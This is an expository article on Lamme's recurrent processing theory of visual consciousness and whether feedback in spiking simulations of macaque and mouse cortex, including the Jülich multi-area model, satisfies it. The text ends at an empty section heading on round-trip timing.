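# Spiking simulations of macaque and mouse cortex, and whether their feedback meets recurrent processing theory

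## Recurrent processing theory and what a spiking simulation computes

Recurrent processing theory is a theory of visual consciousness that Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, has developed since about 2000. Lamme holds that seeing becomes conscious when neurons that have already responded to an image act on each other again, largely through connections from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones. Spiking models come from separate work in computational neuroscience, and simulate the individual electrical impulses, or spikes, of every neuron they include. Several groups have built them for large parts of the cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, in macaques and mice.

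Some of these models contain the backward connections that Lamme considers decisive, but the wiring alone does not show that the models do what he describes, because his theory is about activity. A backward connection in a simulation may carry almost no spikes, or spikes unrelated to any image.

### Neurons, layers and areas

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, mostly on branching fibres called dendrites, and sends its own signals down a long fibre called the axon. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the membrane that encloses the cell, and if the voltage rises far enough, the neuron fires a spike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* defines a spike as a large change in electrical potential across the membrane.

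A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another neuron. A spike that arrives there usually releases a chemical, which raises the receiving neuron's voltage if the synapse is excitatory and holds it down if the synapse is inhibitory. *Building a model of the brain* (Shimoura, Pena and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial review of simulations based on measured wiring, puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and hundreds of trillions of synapses, which is thousands of synapses per neuron.

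Neurons in the cortex lie in layers stacked between the surface of the brain and the white matter beneath. The layers differ in their kinds of cell and in where the axons go. The visual cortex has six layers, and Shimoura and colleagues note that a similar organisation runs through the whole neocortex. Modellers rely heavily on this similarity because it lets them work out the circuit under one small patch of cortex and reuse it as a building block for other patches.

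The cortex is divided into areas, each with its own functions and connections. V1, the primary visual area, receives signals from the eyes through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and its neurons respond to small, simple features such as an edge at a particular angle. V5, also called MT, is sensitive to motion. Neuroscientists arrange the visual areas in a hierarchy, with V1 at the bottom, V2 above it, and the inferior temporal cortex, where some neurons respond to whole faces, near the top. Feedforward connections run up this hierarchy, and interareal feedback runs down it, for example from V2 to V1. Neurons also excite and inhibit others in their own area, which is called local recurrence. Longer sideways links within an area are called horizontal connections.

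### From the feedforward sweep to report

When an image reaches the eye, a first wave of activity, called the feedforward sweep, climbs the hierarchy. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), Lamme estimates that the sweep takes about 10 milliseconds per level and reaches the whole brain, including the regions that prepare movements, within 100 to 150 milliseconds. From their first spikes, neurons are selective for motion, depth, colour or shape, and some for faces. Lamme claims that the sweep by itself gives a person no experience of any of this. He and Pieter Roelfsema were more cautious in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing* (2000), where they called the sweep "probably incapable of yielding visual awareness".

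Part of the evidence comes from masking. When a second picture quickly follows a flashed one, viewers can fail to detect the first, even though it briefly activated neurons in V1, the inferior temporal cortex and even the motor cortex. Lamme thinks the second picture interrupts a later signal, probably feedback. A magnetic pulse over the back of the head about 100 milliseconds after a stimulus also disrupts awareness of it. Over higher areas, the pulse has this effect when it comes earlier, as expected if it interrupts feedback on its way to V1. Consistent with this, Supèr and colleagues (2001) found in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* that V1's activity after 100 milliseconds is weaker when a monkey misses the stimulus.

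Lamme thinks those late signals reflect recurrent processing. Signals pass between higher and lower areas through feedback and between neurons within an area through horizontal connections, so a neuron's response changes after its first spikes. *Feedforward, horizontal, and feedback processing in the visual cortex* presents an early version of the idea, in which a neuron's basic tuning reflects feedforward input, and the later changes that depend on context or attention may reflect the integration of information that underlies perception. For example, a V1 neuron receives direct input from only a tiny patch of the image. Its first spikes depend on the texture in that patch, and its later ones can depend on whether the patch belongs to a figure or to the background.

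At first this exchange may stay within the visual areas. If it spreads to language areas or to the frontoparietal network, the regions at the front and upper side of the brain that serve attention and task control, the person can also report what they see. Lamme ties experience to recurrence among the visual areas, and ties only the report to its spread to frontal areas. The main rival view, the global workspace theory of Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, holds that conscious perception requires the frontoparietal network, because that network makes information available to attention, memory and speech. Dehaene and colleagues classed recurrence that stays in the visual areas as "preconscious" and doubted that science could establish whether any experience accompanies it.

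The dispute concerns cases where recurrent processing occurs but people don't report seeing the stimulus. In a modified version of an experiment by Scholte and colleagues, people watched a stream of black and white letters and reported the white vowels. Squares that differed from their surroundings only in texture sometimes appeared around the letters. Afterwards, half of the participants said they had seen no squares, yet brain recordings showed that the squares had triggered recurrent interactions between several visual areas. More widespread interactions, possibly with the frontoparietal network, occurred only when people reported the squares.

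One could conclude that recurrence in the visual areas is not enough for experience. Lamme replies that the participants may have seen the squares and forgotten them, since a question asked afterwards tests memory. He then argues that masked pictures can activate frontal neurons without any experience, so recurrence must be what matters, not frontal activity. But the masking experiments show only that frontal activity alone is insufficient. Experience could still require both recurrence and frontal involvement, which is close to what Dehaene and colleagues believe.

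Lamme also argues from learning. When neurons in a loop fire together, they meet the condition of the Hebb rule, under which a synapse changes strength if the cells on both sides are active at the same time. He writes that recurrent processing therefore leaves a trace in the brain, unlike a feedforward sweep alone. This is a good reason to think that recurrence is a distinct kind of process, but a weaker reason to think that the process is conscious. Lamme grants that his approach does not by itself solve the "hard problem" of why any brain process should come with experience. He suggests that scientists could simply *define* consciousness as recurrent processing, much as chemists class sodium as a metal whatever it looks like, though he does not claim this definition is ultimately correct. He also leaves open which aspect of recurrence matters for consciousness. Recurrence always comes with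 prolonged firing in high-level neurons, and perhaps prolonged firing would be enough without recurrence.

The argument is still unresolved. Lamme and Dehaene, writing with Mudrik, Boly and other theorists in the review *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, concede that the field has so far failed to converge on any single theory. The choice of theory matters for simulations because a model of only visual areas could contain the decisive process if Lamme is right, but not if Dehaene is. Neither man was considering computers in these arguments. Lamme hoped a neural measure would decide the cases of patients in coma or under anaesthesia, people with locked-in syndrome, and animals, all with living brains.

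### One time step of a simulation

A spiking simulation advances in small steps of time, often a tenth of a millisecond. At each step the computer updates the voltage of every neuron, checks which neurons have reached the point of firing, and passes their spikes on. The simplest common way to do this is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Shimoura and colleagues write its equation as

τ dV/dt = −V + R I

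Here V is the neuron's voltage relative to its resting value, I is the input current, R is the membrane resistance, and τ (tau) is a time constant that sets how quickly the voltage responds. The input current drives the voltage towards R × I, and the leak term, −V, pulls it back towards rest. The equation cannot produce a spike, so the modeller adds a rule that whenever V crosses a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V to a lower value.

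A computer solves the equation in steps of length Δt, and at each step the new voltage is the old voltage plus (Δt/τ) × (−V + R I). Suppose, for illustration, that the time constant is 10 milliseconds, the step 0.1 milliseconds, the resistance 40 megaohms, the current a steady 0.5 nanoamperes, and the threshold 15 millivolts above rest. R × I is then 20 millivolts. If the neuron is at 10 millivolts, the voltage rises by 0.01 × (−10 + 20), or 0.1 millivolts, to 10.1. The next rise is slightly smaller, 0.099 millivolts, because the leak has grown. After 69 steps, about 7 milliseconds, the voltage passes 15 millivolts and the neuron fires. With a current of 0.35 nanoamperes, the voltage would level off at 14 millivolts and the neuron would never fire.

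In a network, most of a neuron's current comes from other neurons. When a neuron fires, the program looks up its synapses, waits out a short delay for each one, and then adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's current. The strength is positive for an excitatory synapse and negative for an inhibitory one. Suppose one excitatory spike adds 0.05 nanoamperes to the neuron above, just before the step that began at 10 millivolts. R × I rises to 22, and the voltage goes to 10.12 instead of 10.1. If the extra current fades with a time constant of 2 milliseconds, a lone spike lifts a resting neuron by about a quarter of a millivolt at its peak, so more than fifty would have to arrive together to make it fire. The whole computation consists of millions of sums like these, repeated ten thousand times for each simulated second, and its output is a list of which neurons fired and when.

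The program handles a feedback spike from V2 to V1 in the same way as a spike between neighbouring neurons. Only the sender's location, the strength and the delay differ. Recurrent processing in Lamme's sense would be a pattern spread over many time steps, in which V1 neurons fire, V2 neurons fire as a result, and the spikes that return from V2 change what the V1 neurons do next. At 10 milliseconds per level, each stage of the sweep would take about a hundred steps, so a simulation's time resolution is more than fine enough to show this pattern if it occurs.

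Synapse models also vary in detail. In the simpler kind, each spike delivers a fixed amount of current. In the kind Shimoura and colleagues describe as conductance-based, the current also depends on the receiving neuron's voltage, and an excitatory spike has less effect as that voltage approaches 0 millivolts on the absolute scale. Synaptic strengths can stay constant or change with activity. Under one widespread rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker when it fires just after. Whether strengths can change matters for Lamme's argument from learning, because in a model with constant strengths, spikes can circulate between areas without causing any lasting change.

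### Point neurons, detailed neurons, and where the wiring comes from

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a point neuron, with one voltage for the entire cell and no dendrites. A biophysically detailed neuron has branches, which the modeller divides into compartments, each with its own voltage and ion currents. Modellers generally compute those currents with equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which describe how channels in the membrane open and close as the voltage changes. These equations produce spikes without a separate rule, but a detailed neuron takes many more calculations than a point neuron. As a compromise, some modellers give a point neuron a second variable, which lets it reproduce more of the firing patterns of real cells. Others merge groups of neurons into one average unit, so the model no longer computes individual spikes.

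A point neuron model leaves out the positions of synapses and treats every input as arriving at the same place. In the cortex, much feedback arrives on the outer branches of dendrites, far from the cell body, where it may affect the neuron differently from an input closer in. How much this matters for recurrent processing theory depends on which part of the theory one considers essential. Lamme's stages are defined by which areas interact and when, and point neurons can represent that. But he also suggests that an explanation may lie in the molecular machinery of recurrence, particularly the NMDA receptor, a synaptic receptor important for learning. Someone who took that suggestion seriously would want a more detailed model of the neuron.

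The other large choice is the wiring. Data-driven models base it on measurements from recordings of connected cells, tracers that travel along axons, electron microscopy, and, for long-range routes, brain scans. Shimoura and colleagues describe the aim as replicating the circuitry of a particular brain region as faithfully as possible. With point neurons, this usually means replicating its statistics. If experiments find that neurons of one type contact neurons of another in one pair out of twenty, the program connects five per cent of such pairs at random. The resulting network has realistic proportions of connections but does not reproduce any animal's exact wiring.

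A task-built model is designed for a particular task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Its designers train the network by adjusting its connection strengths until it does the task well, and they may or may not include loops. They judge it mainly by its performance. The builders of a data-driven model usually judge theirs by whether its activity resembles recordings from real brains, and they often give it no task.

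The two kinds of model can therefore fall short of Lamme's description in opposite ways. A task-built network may recognise faces without any feedback. A data-driven network may have realistic numbers of axons running from V2 to V1, ending in the right layers, and still contain no neuron that responds to a face, because average connection probabilities carry little information about which neuron should connect to which. Lamme's recurrent processing is an exchange between areas that have each extracted something from an image. If a model's higher areas have extracted nothing, their feedback can still change how V1 fires, but it carries no information about the image.

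## What a simulation would have to show to satisfy the theory

A V1 neuron's receptive field is the small region in which a stimulus by itself makes the neuron fire. To test whether feedback carries information about an image to V1, an experimenter can keep the part of the image inside the receptive field constant and change only what surrounds it. If the neuron then fires differently, it must have received a signal about the surroundings from other neurons. Lamme used this design on monkeys, later groups used it on mice, and a modeller can use it on a simulation.

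### Figures and backgrounds in monkeys

Lamme (1995), in *The neurophysiology of figure-ground segregation in primary visual cortex*, recorded V1 neurons in awake macaques viewing a screen of short lines or moving dots. In one square patch, the lines had a different orientation or the dots moved in a different direction, so the patch stood out as a figure. The monkeys had learned to move their eyes to it. Almost every cell fired more strongly when the texture in its receptive field belonged to the figure than when it belonged to the background. The figures were several times wider than a receptive field, so a neuron whose receptive field lay at the centre of one received direct input from uniform texture with no border.

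The extra firing takes time to develop. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* describes experiments by Lamme and Roelfsema in which a square of lines appeared briefly on a background of oppositely oriented lines. About 40 milliseconds after the display appeared, V1 neurons responded according to line orientation. About 40 milliseconds later they responded to the borders of the square, and after another 40 milliseconds to the square as a whole. At Lamme's estimate of 10 milliseconds per level, a signal could climb four levels of the hierarchy and come back down in the 80 milliseconds between the first and last of these responses.

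Timing alone can't show where the late signal comes from, since slow horizontal connections inside V1 could also produce a delay. Better evidence comes from a lesion experiment in which removing the visual areas beyond V1 left V1 neurons sharply selective for orientation and borders but unable to distinguish figure from background. This links figure-ground separation to the higher areas, but the lesion also removes any indirect influence they have on V1, for example through the thalamus.

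Supèr and colleagues found that the late activity was weaker when a monkey missed a figure. *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* reports further results that place this activity between the purely sensory stage and the stages for decision and movement. This addresses the concern that the late activity reflects the monkey's decision to move its eyes, which it doesn't make on missed trials. Attention is harder to rule out because the figure signal in V1 also grows when a monkey attends to the figure, so part of the difference between seen and missed figures may be a difference in attention.

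In *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998) used implanted electrodes to record the combined spikes of small groups of V1 neurons in awake and anaesthetised monkeys. They kept the stimulus inside the receptive field identical across trials and varied where the figure lay relative to it. In awake animals, the extra activity evoked by the figure spread over it in a way that closely matched what a viewer perceives. Under anaesthesia this activity was largely missing, though the neurons kept their ordinary tuning. They concluded that V1 has two regimes of activity with separate mechanisms, only one of which depends on the animal being awake.

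This is what Lamme's theory predicts, but anaesthetics have many effects. Isoflurane, for example, affects bottom-up and top-down connections differently in the auditory cortex of rodents. If it weakens feedback directly, the drug could have removed both the monkeys' late V1 activity and their consciousness, without one loss causing the other. *Population coding of figure and ground in natural image patches* reports weak figure-ground signals, starting at about 79 milliseconds, in V4, a visual area midway up the hierarchy. Those monkeys received fentanyl, which relieved pain without making them unconscious, whereas the 1998 experiment used isoflurane. The difference in drug or in visual area might explain why the signals survived.

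### Feedback and late activity in mice

Researchers can intervene more precisely in mice. With optogenetics, they make chosen neurons sensitive to light and can then silence them at a chosen moment.

The method is useful here only if mice can tell figures from backgrounds. Schnabel, Bossens and colleagues (2018), in *Figure-ground perception in the awake mouse and neuronal activity*, trained mice to touch whichever of two screens showed a circle. Training began with circles lighter or darker than the background and ended with a striped circle on a background whose stripes ran at right angles to the circle's. Because either the circle or the background could have the vertical stripes, the mice could not succeed by learning one orientation. They still detected the circle when its size or position changed or its stripes were shifted.

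Schnabel and colleagues then recorded from V1 in four other awake mice that watched such displays without a task. The circle was about twice as wide as a receptive field, compared with about four times in the earlier monkey work. Neurons fired more for the figure than for the background, and most when the border fell in their receptive fields. They also responded when their receptive fields contained only plain grey and the stripes lay outside them. The extra activity seemed to come from synapses in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex.

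*Feedback Generates a Second Receptive Field in Neurons of Visual Cortex* (Keller, Roth and Scanziani, 2020) found that some excitatory neurons in mouse V1 can also be excited by a stimulus in a second receptive field, which surrounds the ordinary one. Responses to a stimulus there started later and developed more slowly. Silencing the higher visual areas or anaesthetising the mice reduced these responses more than the ordinary ones. These neurons were in layers that receive strong feedback, and none were in the main input layer. A large uniform pattern covering both regions suppressed the response, so the neurons were not simply adding up all the light around them.

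Responses like these might reflect only contrast with the surroundings, rather than seeing an object. *Contextual drive of neuronal responses in mouse V1* helps to separate the two by comparing responses to grey disks on different backgrounds, which made some disks look like objects in front of the pattern and others like holes in it. The late V1 response was strongest for the disks that looked like objects. It was also strongest in the layers that receive feedback.

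Roelfsema's group then asked whether mice need the late activity to perceive figures. They let V1 respond to an image, then silenced it with light after a delay. This impaired the mice's ability to find a figure that differed from its background only in texture, although V1 had already sent its first response to higher areas. In a separate test, silencing the higher areas reduced the extra V1 activity for figures. Mice can detect simple stimuli to some extent without V1, so the finding applies to separating figure from background, not to every kind of visual detection. Late silencing also stops everything else V1 is doing at that moment, including its local recurrence and its output to higher areas. The experiment therefore shows that mice need late V1 activity for the task, and the evidence linking that activity to feedback comes from silencing the higher areas.

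*Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* reports that no neuron recorded in mouse V1 or two higher areas responded consistently to figures across all the textures tested. Schnabel and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which V1 in anaesthetised mice responded more strongly to figures than to backgrounds, mainly in layer 4 and the layers above it. This difference can therefore arise without wakefulness, so its presence alone in a simulation would be weak evidence of the processing Lamme describes.

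### Five tests

Together, the experiments suggest five things to look for in a simulation.

1. A closed loop between areas. The lower area must drive a simulated higher area, and the spikes that the higher area sends back must depend on what it received. If the modeller supplies the feedback from a recording or a random generator, the loop is open, and nothing the lower area does can affect its own feedback.

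2. A feedforward sweep that a stimulus drives. After an image appears, responses should start in V1 and reach the higher areas in order, and the neurons should be selective for something in the image. Activity that rises and falls without a stimulus doesn't qualify, however realistic its rhythm.

3. A returning signal that changes the lower area's later response. The modeller compares V1's activity with and without feedback, starting after its first spikes. In monkeys, the first responses to line orientation came at about 40 milliseconds, so the change should appear later than that.

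4. A later response that carries perceptual organisation. With the same texture inside its receptive field, a V1 neuron should fire differently when that texture belongs to a figure. The receptive field should lie at the centre of the figure, because the border produces extra firing by a different and earlier process.

5. Loss of that response when the feedback is gone. V1 should keep its early tuning and lose much or all of the difference between figure and background, as happened when experimenters removed the higher areas of monkeys. Since silencing higher areas in mice reduced the difference without necessarily abolishing it, a large drop is a fairer standard than a drop to zero.

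A simulation might show that feedback changes V1 and still fail to group parts of a scene into figures. Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues (2018), in *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex*, used light to reduce the feedback from V2 to V1. The V1 receptive fields became larger, responses to small stimuli inside them weakened, and responses to stimuli extending just beyond them grew. Feedback clearly affected V1, but a neuron can adjust how strongly it responds to stimuli of different sizes without any signal about which parts of the scene belong together.

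Removing feedback from a simulation may quiet V1 for reasons unrelated to the image, because spikes from a higher area supply a good deal of general excitation. A better comparison replaces the feedback with random spikes at the same average rate. If the figure signal disappears while overall firing stays similar, the signal must have depended on the timing or pattern of the feedback. If the signal survives, the feedback was only supplying excitation.

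In other respects a modeller has an easier task than an experimenter. The modeller can save the state of the whole network, then run it once with feedback and once without, using the same random numbers both times. The two runs are identical until the first feedback spike would have arrived. After that, one missing spike can alter many later ones, so the modeller still has to average over repeated presentations, but the comparison avoids the side effects of anaesthetics and lesions.

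Mice lack a figure signal that generalises across textures, so a faithful mouse model should lack one too, and a fair test would use the simpler orientation and grey-disk displays. The effect of feedback also depends on position in the visual field. Fişek, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex*, stimulated neurons in a higher visual area of mice and observed the effect on V1. Feedback was relatively suppressive when the stimulated neurons and the V1 neurons represented the same part of the visual field, and relatively facilitating when they represented different parts. A model that connects the areas without regard to position would not reproduce this pattern.

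### The permissive reading and the small network argument

The five tests assume a demanding reading of recurrent processing theory, in which consciousness depends on cortical areas exchanging signals about the contents of an image. If Lamme's proposal to define consciousness as recurrent processing is taken literally, any recurrence is enough, even between two neurons that excite each other. The demanding reading is closer to his evidence, which comes from animals and people looking at displays.

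One of Lamme's own results counts against the permissive reading. V1 neurons in an anaesthetised monkey lose their late activity, but they keep their local connections and still fire, so some spikes presumably go back and forth between them. If every such exchange made an animal conscious, the anaesthetised monkeys would have been conscious too. Someone could reply that the monkeys had some faint experience, but then the loss of late activity would no longer distinguish unconscious monkeys from conscious ones.

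Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, raise a more general difficulty for theories of this kind. Applied to recurrence, their argument runs as follows:

1. If recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, every system with recurrence is conscious.
2. Two interconnected neurons form a system with recurrence.
3. Two interconnected neurons are not conscious.
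4. Therefore recurrence is not sufficient for consciousness.

Herzog and colleagues make the same argument against other theories. If synchronised firing were enough for consciousness, three interconnected neurons firing in step would be conscious, and if a loop between perception and action were enough, a thermostat would be too.

Herzog and colleagues consider several further requirements one might naturally add, and argue that a small network can meet each of them or that adding it makes no difference. Attention needs only an extra input from a second group of neurons, which can also be very small. A pocket calculator performs a cognitive task, finding the square root of 2, better than most people, presumably without experience. The three researchers also see no obvious reason why a line of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, should be any more capable of consciousness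 than a line of three.

Complexity is the most serious candidate, because it concerns how neurons interact and not just how many there are. Herzog and colleagues consider a measure by Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, which is high when a group of neurons interacts strongly within itself, connects loosely to the rest and has many possible states. They describe nine neurons in three groups of three that score well on it. Each neuron's state has p bits, so it has 2 to the power p possible states. In each group, the three neurons agree on the first bit by majority vote within 100 milliseconds, on the second within the next 50, and so on, halving the time at each vote. The p votes take 200 × (1 − 1/2^p) milliseconds in total, which is always less than 200, so p has no upper limit.

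The construction works for abstract units, but it would not work for spiking neurons with large p, because the tenth vote would have to finish in about a fifth of a millisecond, less than the duration of a spike. The timing is more realistic with three or four bits, and a defender of the argument could say that even a modest number of states is enough, or could add neurons.

Herzog and colleagues report Lamme's answer that even small networks may have a very small amount of consciousness. It is unclear how these small amounts would combine. If two separate networks of three neurons are each slightly conscious and someone connects them, does one consciousness result, or two, or as many as there are loops? Herzog and colleagues think nobody has explained why many conscious elements should add up to the single experience people report. This is a gap in Lamme's answer, though not a contradiction.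 Their own argument also has a weakness, since its claim that two neurons aren't conscious rests on what people are willing to believe and not on any measurement.

The demanding reading rules out a network of two neurons, but a somewhat larger toy network can pass all five tests. Its input is a row of nine patches, each with vertical or horizontal lines. The lower area has eighteen neurons, one for each orientation in each patch. The higher area has two neurons. One fires only when the middle three patches are vertical and the outer six are horizontal, and the other fires only in the opposite case. Both send weak excitation back to the lower neurons for the middle three patches, enough to increase ongoing firing but not to start it.

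When all nine patches are vertical, neither higher neuron fires, and the middle patches get no extra excitation. When only the middle three are vertical, feedback makes the lower neurons there fire faster. The later response therefore separates figure from background, and cutting the feedback removes this separation. Anyone who finds it absurd that this network of twenty neurons could be conscious has to treat the five tests as necessary at most, and say what else is required.

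Herzog and colleagues take a similar view of recurrence. They accept that it matters and describe it as one part of a sufficient condition whose other parts are still unknown. They offer the small network argument as a benchmark that any model of consciousness should meet. Herzog returned to such standards in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020).

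The permissive reading is also less useful for comparing simulations. Almost any spiking network with connections inside an area contains neurons that act on each other, so nearly all of them would satisfy it, including small ones that were not built to model vision. The demanding reading can at least distinguish between models.

### Two indicators from research on AI

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took a position between these readings in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report on how to assess AI systems for consciousness. They assumed that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, and drew a list of "indicator properties" from several scientific theories. A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness, though no single property is decisive.

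Two of the indicators come from recurrent processing theory. The first is that the parts of a system that handle its input use algorithmic recurrence, meaning they apply the same operations repeatedly, with later rounds working on the results of earlier ones. The second is that those parts generate organised, integrated perceptual representations, such as a scene in which objects are distinct from the background and from each other. The shorter version the group published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025 keeps both.

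Algorithmic recurrence is easy to satisfy. Many ordinary AI systems have it, and so would a spiking simulation that receives images and contains loops. This indicator resembles the permissive reading, except that it would not count loops in a network that processes no input. The indicator about organised representations is much closer to the test for figure and background. A spiking network whose higher areas have extracted nothing from the image would not satisfy this second indicator.

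The main difference from the five tests is that the two indicators don't have to be connected. A network could have both if it sorted an image into objects in a single feedforward pass and also contained loops that contributed nothing to the sorting. Cutting its feedback would then leave its representation of the objects intact. In Lamme's account the recurrence produces the organisation, and the modeller can check this by removing the feedback. A looser standard may be reasonable for AI systems, because researchers often want to compare very different designs, but the stricter test can be run on a simulation that copies the connections of a visual cortex, and it is more informative.

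### What no test of activity can settle

Even if a simulation met every requirement, it would remain unclear whether late activity is conscious perception or only tends to accompany it. In binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture and the viewer sees mainly one of them at a time. Researchers originally linked changes in early visual responses during rivalry in primates directly to conscious perception. *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* reports that conflict between the two eyes also weakened responses in anaesthetised mice. In 127 cells from five animals, the suppression was strong under isoflurane and xylazine. A neural response can therefore track what waking subjects see and also occur in subjects that presumably see nothing.

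Supèr and colleagues could sort their recordings by whether the monkey detected the figure. A simulation of the visual areas alone has no behaviour to sort by. A modeller could add a decision stage that reports a figure whenever V1's late activity is high enough, but its reports would then match that activity by design.

A record of spikes also omits the mechanisms that produced them. According to Schnabel and colleagues, the first feedforward responses rely mainly on AMPA receptors, which are fast and excitatory, while the later filling-in of a figure depends on NMDA receptors. A network without simulated NMDA receptors might produce the same late spikes as a network with them. If Lamme is right that these receptors are part of the explanation of consciousness, the two networks would pass the same tests but differ in a way that matters for consciousness.

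A similar problem affects the loop itself. Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog argued in 2019 that any network with loops can be unfolded into a purely feedforward network that gives the same outputs over a limited time. The unfolded network has a separate copy of all the neurons for each time step, and each copy passes its results to the next. One simulated second at steps of a tenth of a millisecond would become a chain of ten thousand copies, with the same spikes at the same times but no neuron acting on its own past. Whether such a chain would count as recurrent depends on how the computation is organised, and the record of which neurons fired and when would be identical for the chain and the original network.

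## How feedback between areas is wired into the macaque model

Whether a simulation can contain a closed loop between areas depends first on its wiring. The multi-area model, built by a group at Jülich Research Centre in Germany, covers 32 areas of macaque cortex involved in vision, from V1 to two areas in the frontal lobe. It has 4.13 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*, describe it as the first spiking model of several cortical areas at full density, meaning each neuron has a realistic number of synapses.

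### A square millimetre of each area

The group represents each area by the cortex beneath one square millimetre of its surface. Each patch has four layers (2/3, 4, 5 and 6), with one excitatory and one inhibitory population of neurons per layer. Each area therefore has eight populations, except area TH, which lacks layer 4 and has six, for a total of 254 (31 × 8 + 6). For every pair of populations, the group calculates how many synapses run from one to the other, and the program then picks at random which neurons they connect.

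The V1 patch has 197,936 neurons and the TH patch has 73,251. Schmidt and colleagues put the real V1 at about 300 million neurons, so the model contains roughly one in 1,500 of them. *Full-density multi-scale account of structure and dynamics of macaque visual cortex* (Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the work, explains why the patches are this size. A cortical neuron has around 10,000 inputs, and nearby neurons connect with a probability of about 10%, so a circuit needs roughly 100,000 neurons before most of a neuron's inputs can come from inside it. Earlier large simulations had reduced the number of synapses per neuron, which changes how a network behaves.

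The full derivation of the wiring is in a companion paper. Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex*, divide the synapses onto an average neuron by where they come from:

- 50.1% come from neurons in the same patch.
- 28.5% come from neurons in the same area but outside the patch.
- 18.1% come from the other modelled areas.
- 3.3% come from the rest of the brain.

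The program simulates the sending neurons only for synapses from the same patch and from the other modelled areas. The remaining synapses receive random spikes at a constant average rate. They make up about 32% of the total by these figures, and about 35% in the 2018 simulations.

Connections inside a patch follow a model of one square millimetre of sensory cortex that Potjans and Diesmann built mostly from measurements in rats and cats and published in 2014. Schmidt and colleagues adapted it to each area's layers and cell densities but kept the proportions between its connections the same in every area. They had no comparable data for macaques.

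### From tracer injections to synapses

To find out which areas connect, anatomists inject a tracer into an animal's cortex. Some tracers enter the ends of axons and travel back to the cell bodies, so injecting V1 labels neurons in V2 and in any other area that sends axons to the injection site. The Jülich group links two areas if the connection appears in CoCoMac, a database of hundreds of macaque tracing studies, or in newer experiments by Markov and colleagues. CoCoMac alone links 45% of the pairs, counting each direction separately. Adding the newer experiments raises this to 62%.

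The number of synapses from one area to another is set by the fraction of labelled neurons. Suppose a tracer injection into V1 labels 10,000 neurons, 150 of them in a particular higher area. In the model, that area then supplies 1.5% of V1's synapses, or about 59 of the 3,950 that an average V1 neuron receives. This conversion assumes that a neuron makes the same number of synapses in V1 wherever its cell body lies. Schmidt and colleagues cite evidence that the number differs between feedforward and feedback axons, so feedback in the model could be consistently too strong or too weak.

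Where nobody has made an injection, the group estimates the fraction from distance. Labelled neurons become scarcer the farther an area lies from the injection site, and a fit to the available data gives

fraction = 0.045 × e^(−0.11 d)

where d is the distance in millimetres. The fraction halves about every 6 millimetres. At 10 millimetres the formula gives 0.015, the same as in the example above, and at 35 millimetres it gives about 0.001, or four synapses per V1 neuron. The group then rescales the fractions so that each area's inputs add up to the right total. The measured fractions scatter widely around the fitted line, and the paper warns readers to interpret individual entries in the wiring table with care.

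The group then decides which layers a connection links by the share of labelled neurons that lie above layer 4. If more than 65% do, they call the connection feedforward and, unless tracing data show otherwise, end its axons in layer 4. If fewer than 35% do, they call it feedback and end its axons in every layer except 4. Connections in between count as lateral. For example, if 20 of 100 labelled neurons in V2 lie above layer 4, the V2-to-V1 connection is feedback, with a fifth of its synapses coming from layer 2/3 and the rest from layers 5 and 6.

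"Feedback" here therefore refers to a connection's layer pattern. *'Hierarchy' in the organization of brain networks* (Hilgetag and Goulas, 2020) distinguishes at least four meanings of a hierarchy of areas, including a sequence of connections, a gradient of features and a sorting by layer pattern. These need not match. Lamme's theory concerns the order in which areas respond to an image, and a connection that the model classes as feedback could in principle link two areas that respond at nearly the same time.

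Finally, the group assigns each synapse to a receiving neuron. A synapse in layer 2/3 may belong to a neuron whose cell body is in a deeper layer, because dendrites can extend up through several layers. The group uses the shapes of reconstructed cat neurons to estimate which cells have dendrites in which layers. It places 93% of feedback synapses on excitatory cells, an average of published values between 87% and 98%. In the resulting model, excitatory neurons in layer 4 receive more feedback than those in layer 2/3, although no feedback axon ends in layer 4. Researchers have found feedback onto layer 4 cells in the auditory cortex of mice, but not yet in primates. This layer 4 feedback also fits poorly with the mouse experiments of Keller, Roth and Scanziani, who found no neurons with a second, feedback-dependent receptive field in V1's main input layer. But a neuron can receive feedback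 synapses without responding strongly to them, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

How much of this is measured varies from step to step:

| Property | Direct data | Rule for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron density by layer | 14 of 32 areas | Average of areas with similar layering |
| Whether a connection exists | 76% of pairs | No connection |
| Number of synapses | Inputs to 11 areas | Exponential fall-off with distance |
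| Layers where a connection starts | About a quarter of connections | Ratio of the two areas' neuron densities |
| Layers where it ends | 29% of connections | Inferred from the starting layers |

Which areas connect to each other is much better established than how strongly they connect or through which layers, and this matters most for a closed loop. For about a quarter of the pairs of areas, nobody knows whether a connection exists. The model leaves these pairs unconnected, so the real cortex may have more loops than the model.

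### How long a round trip takes

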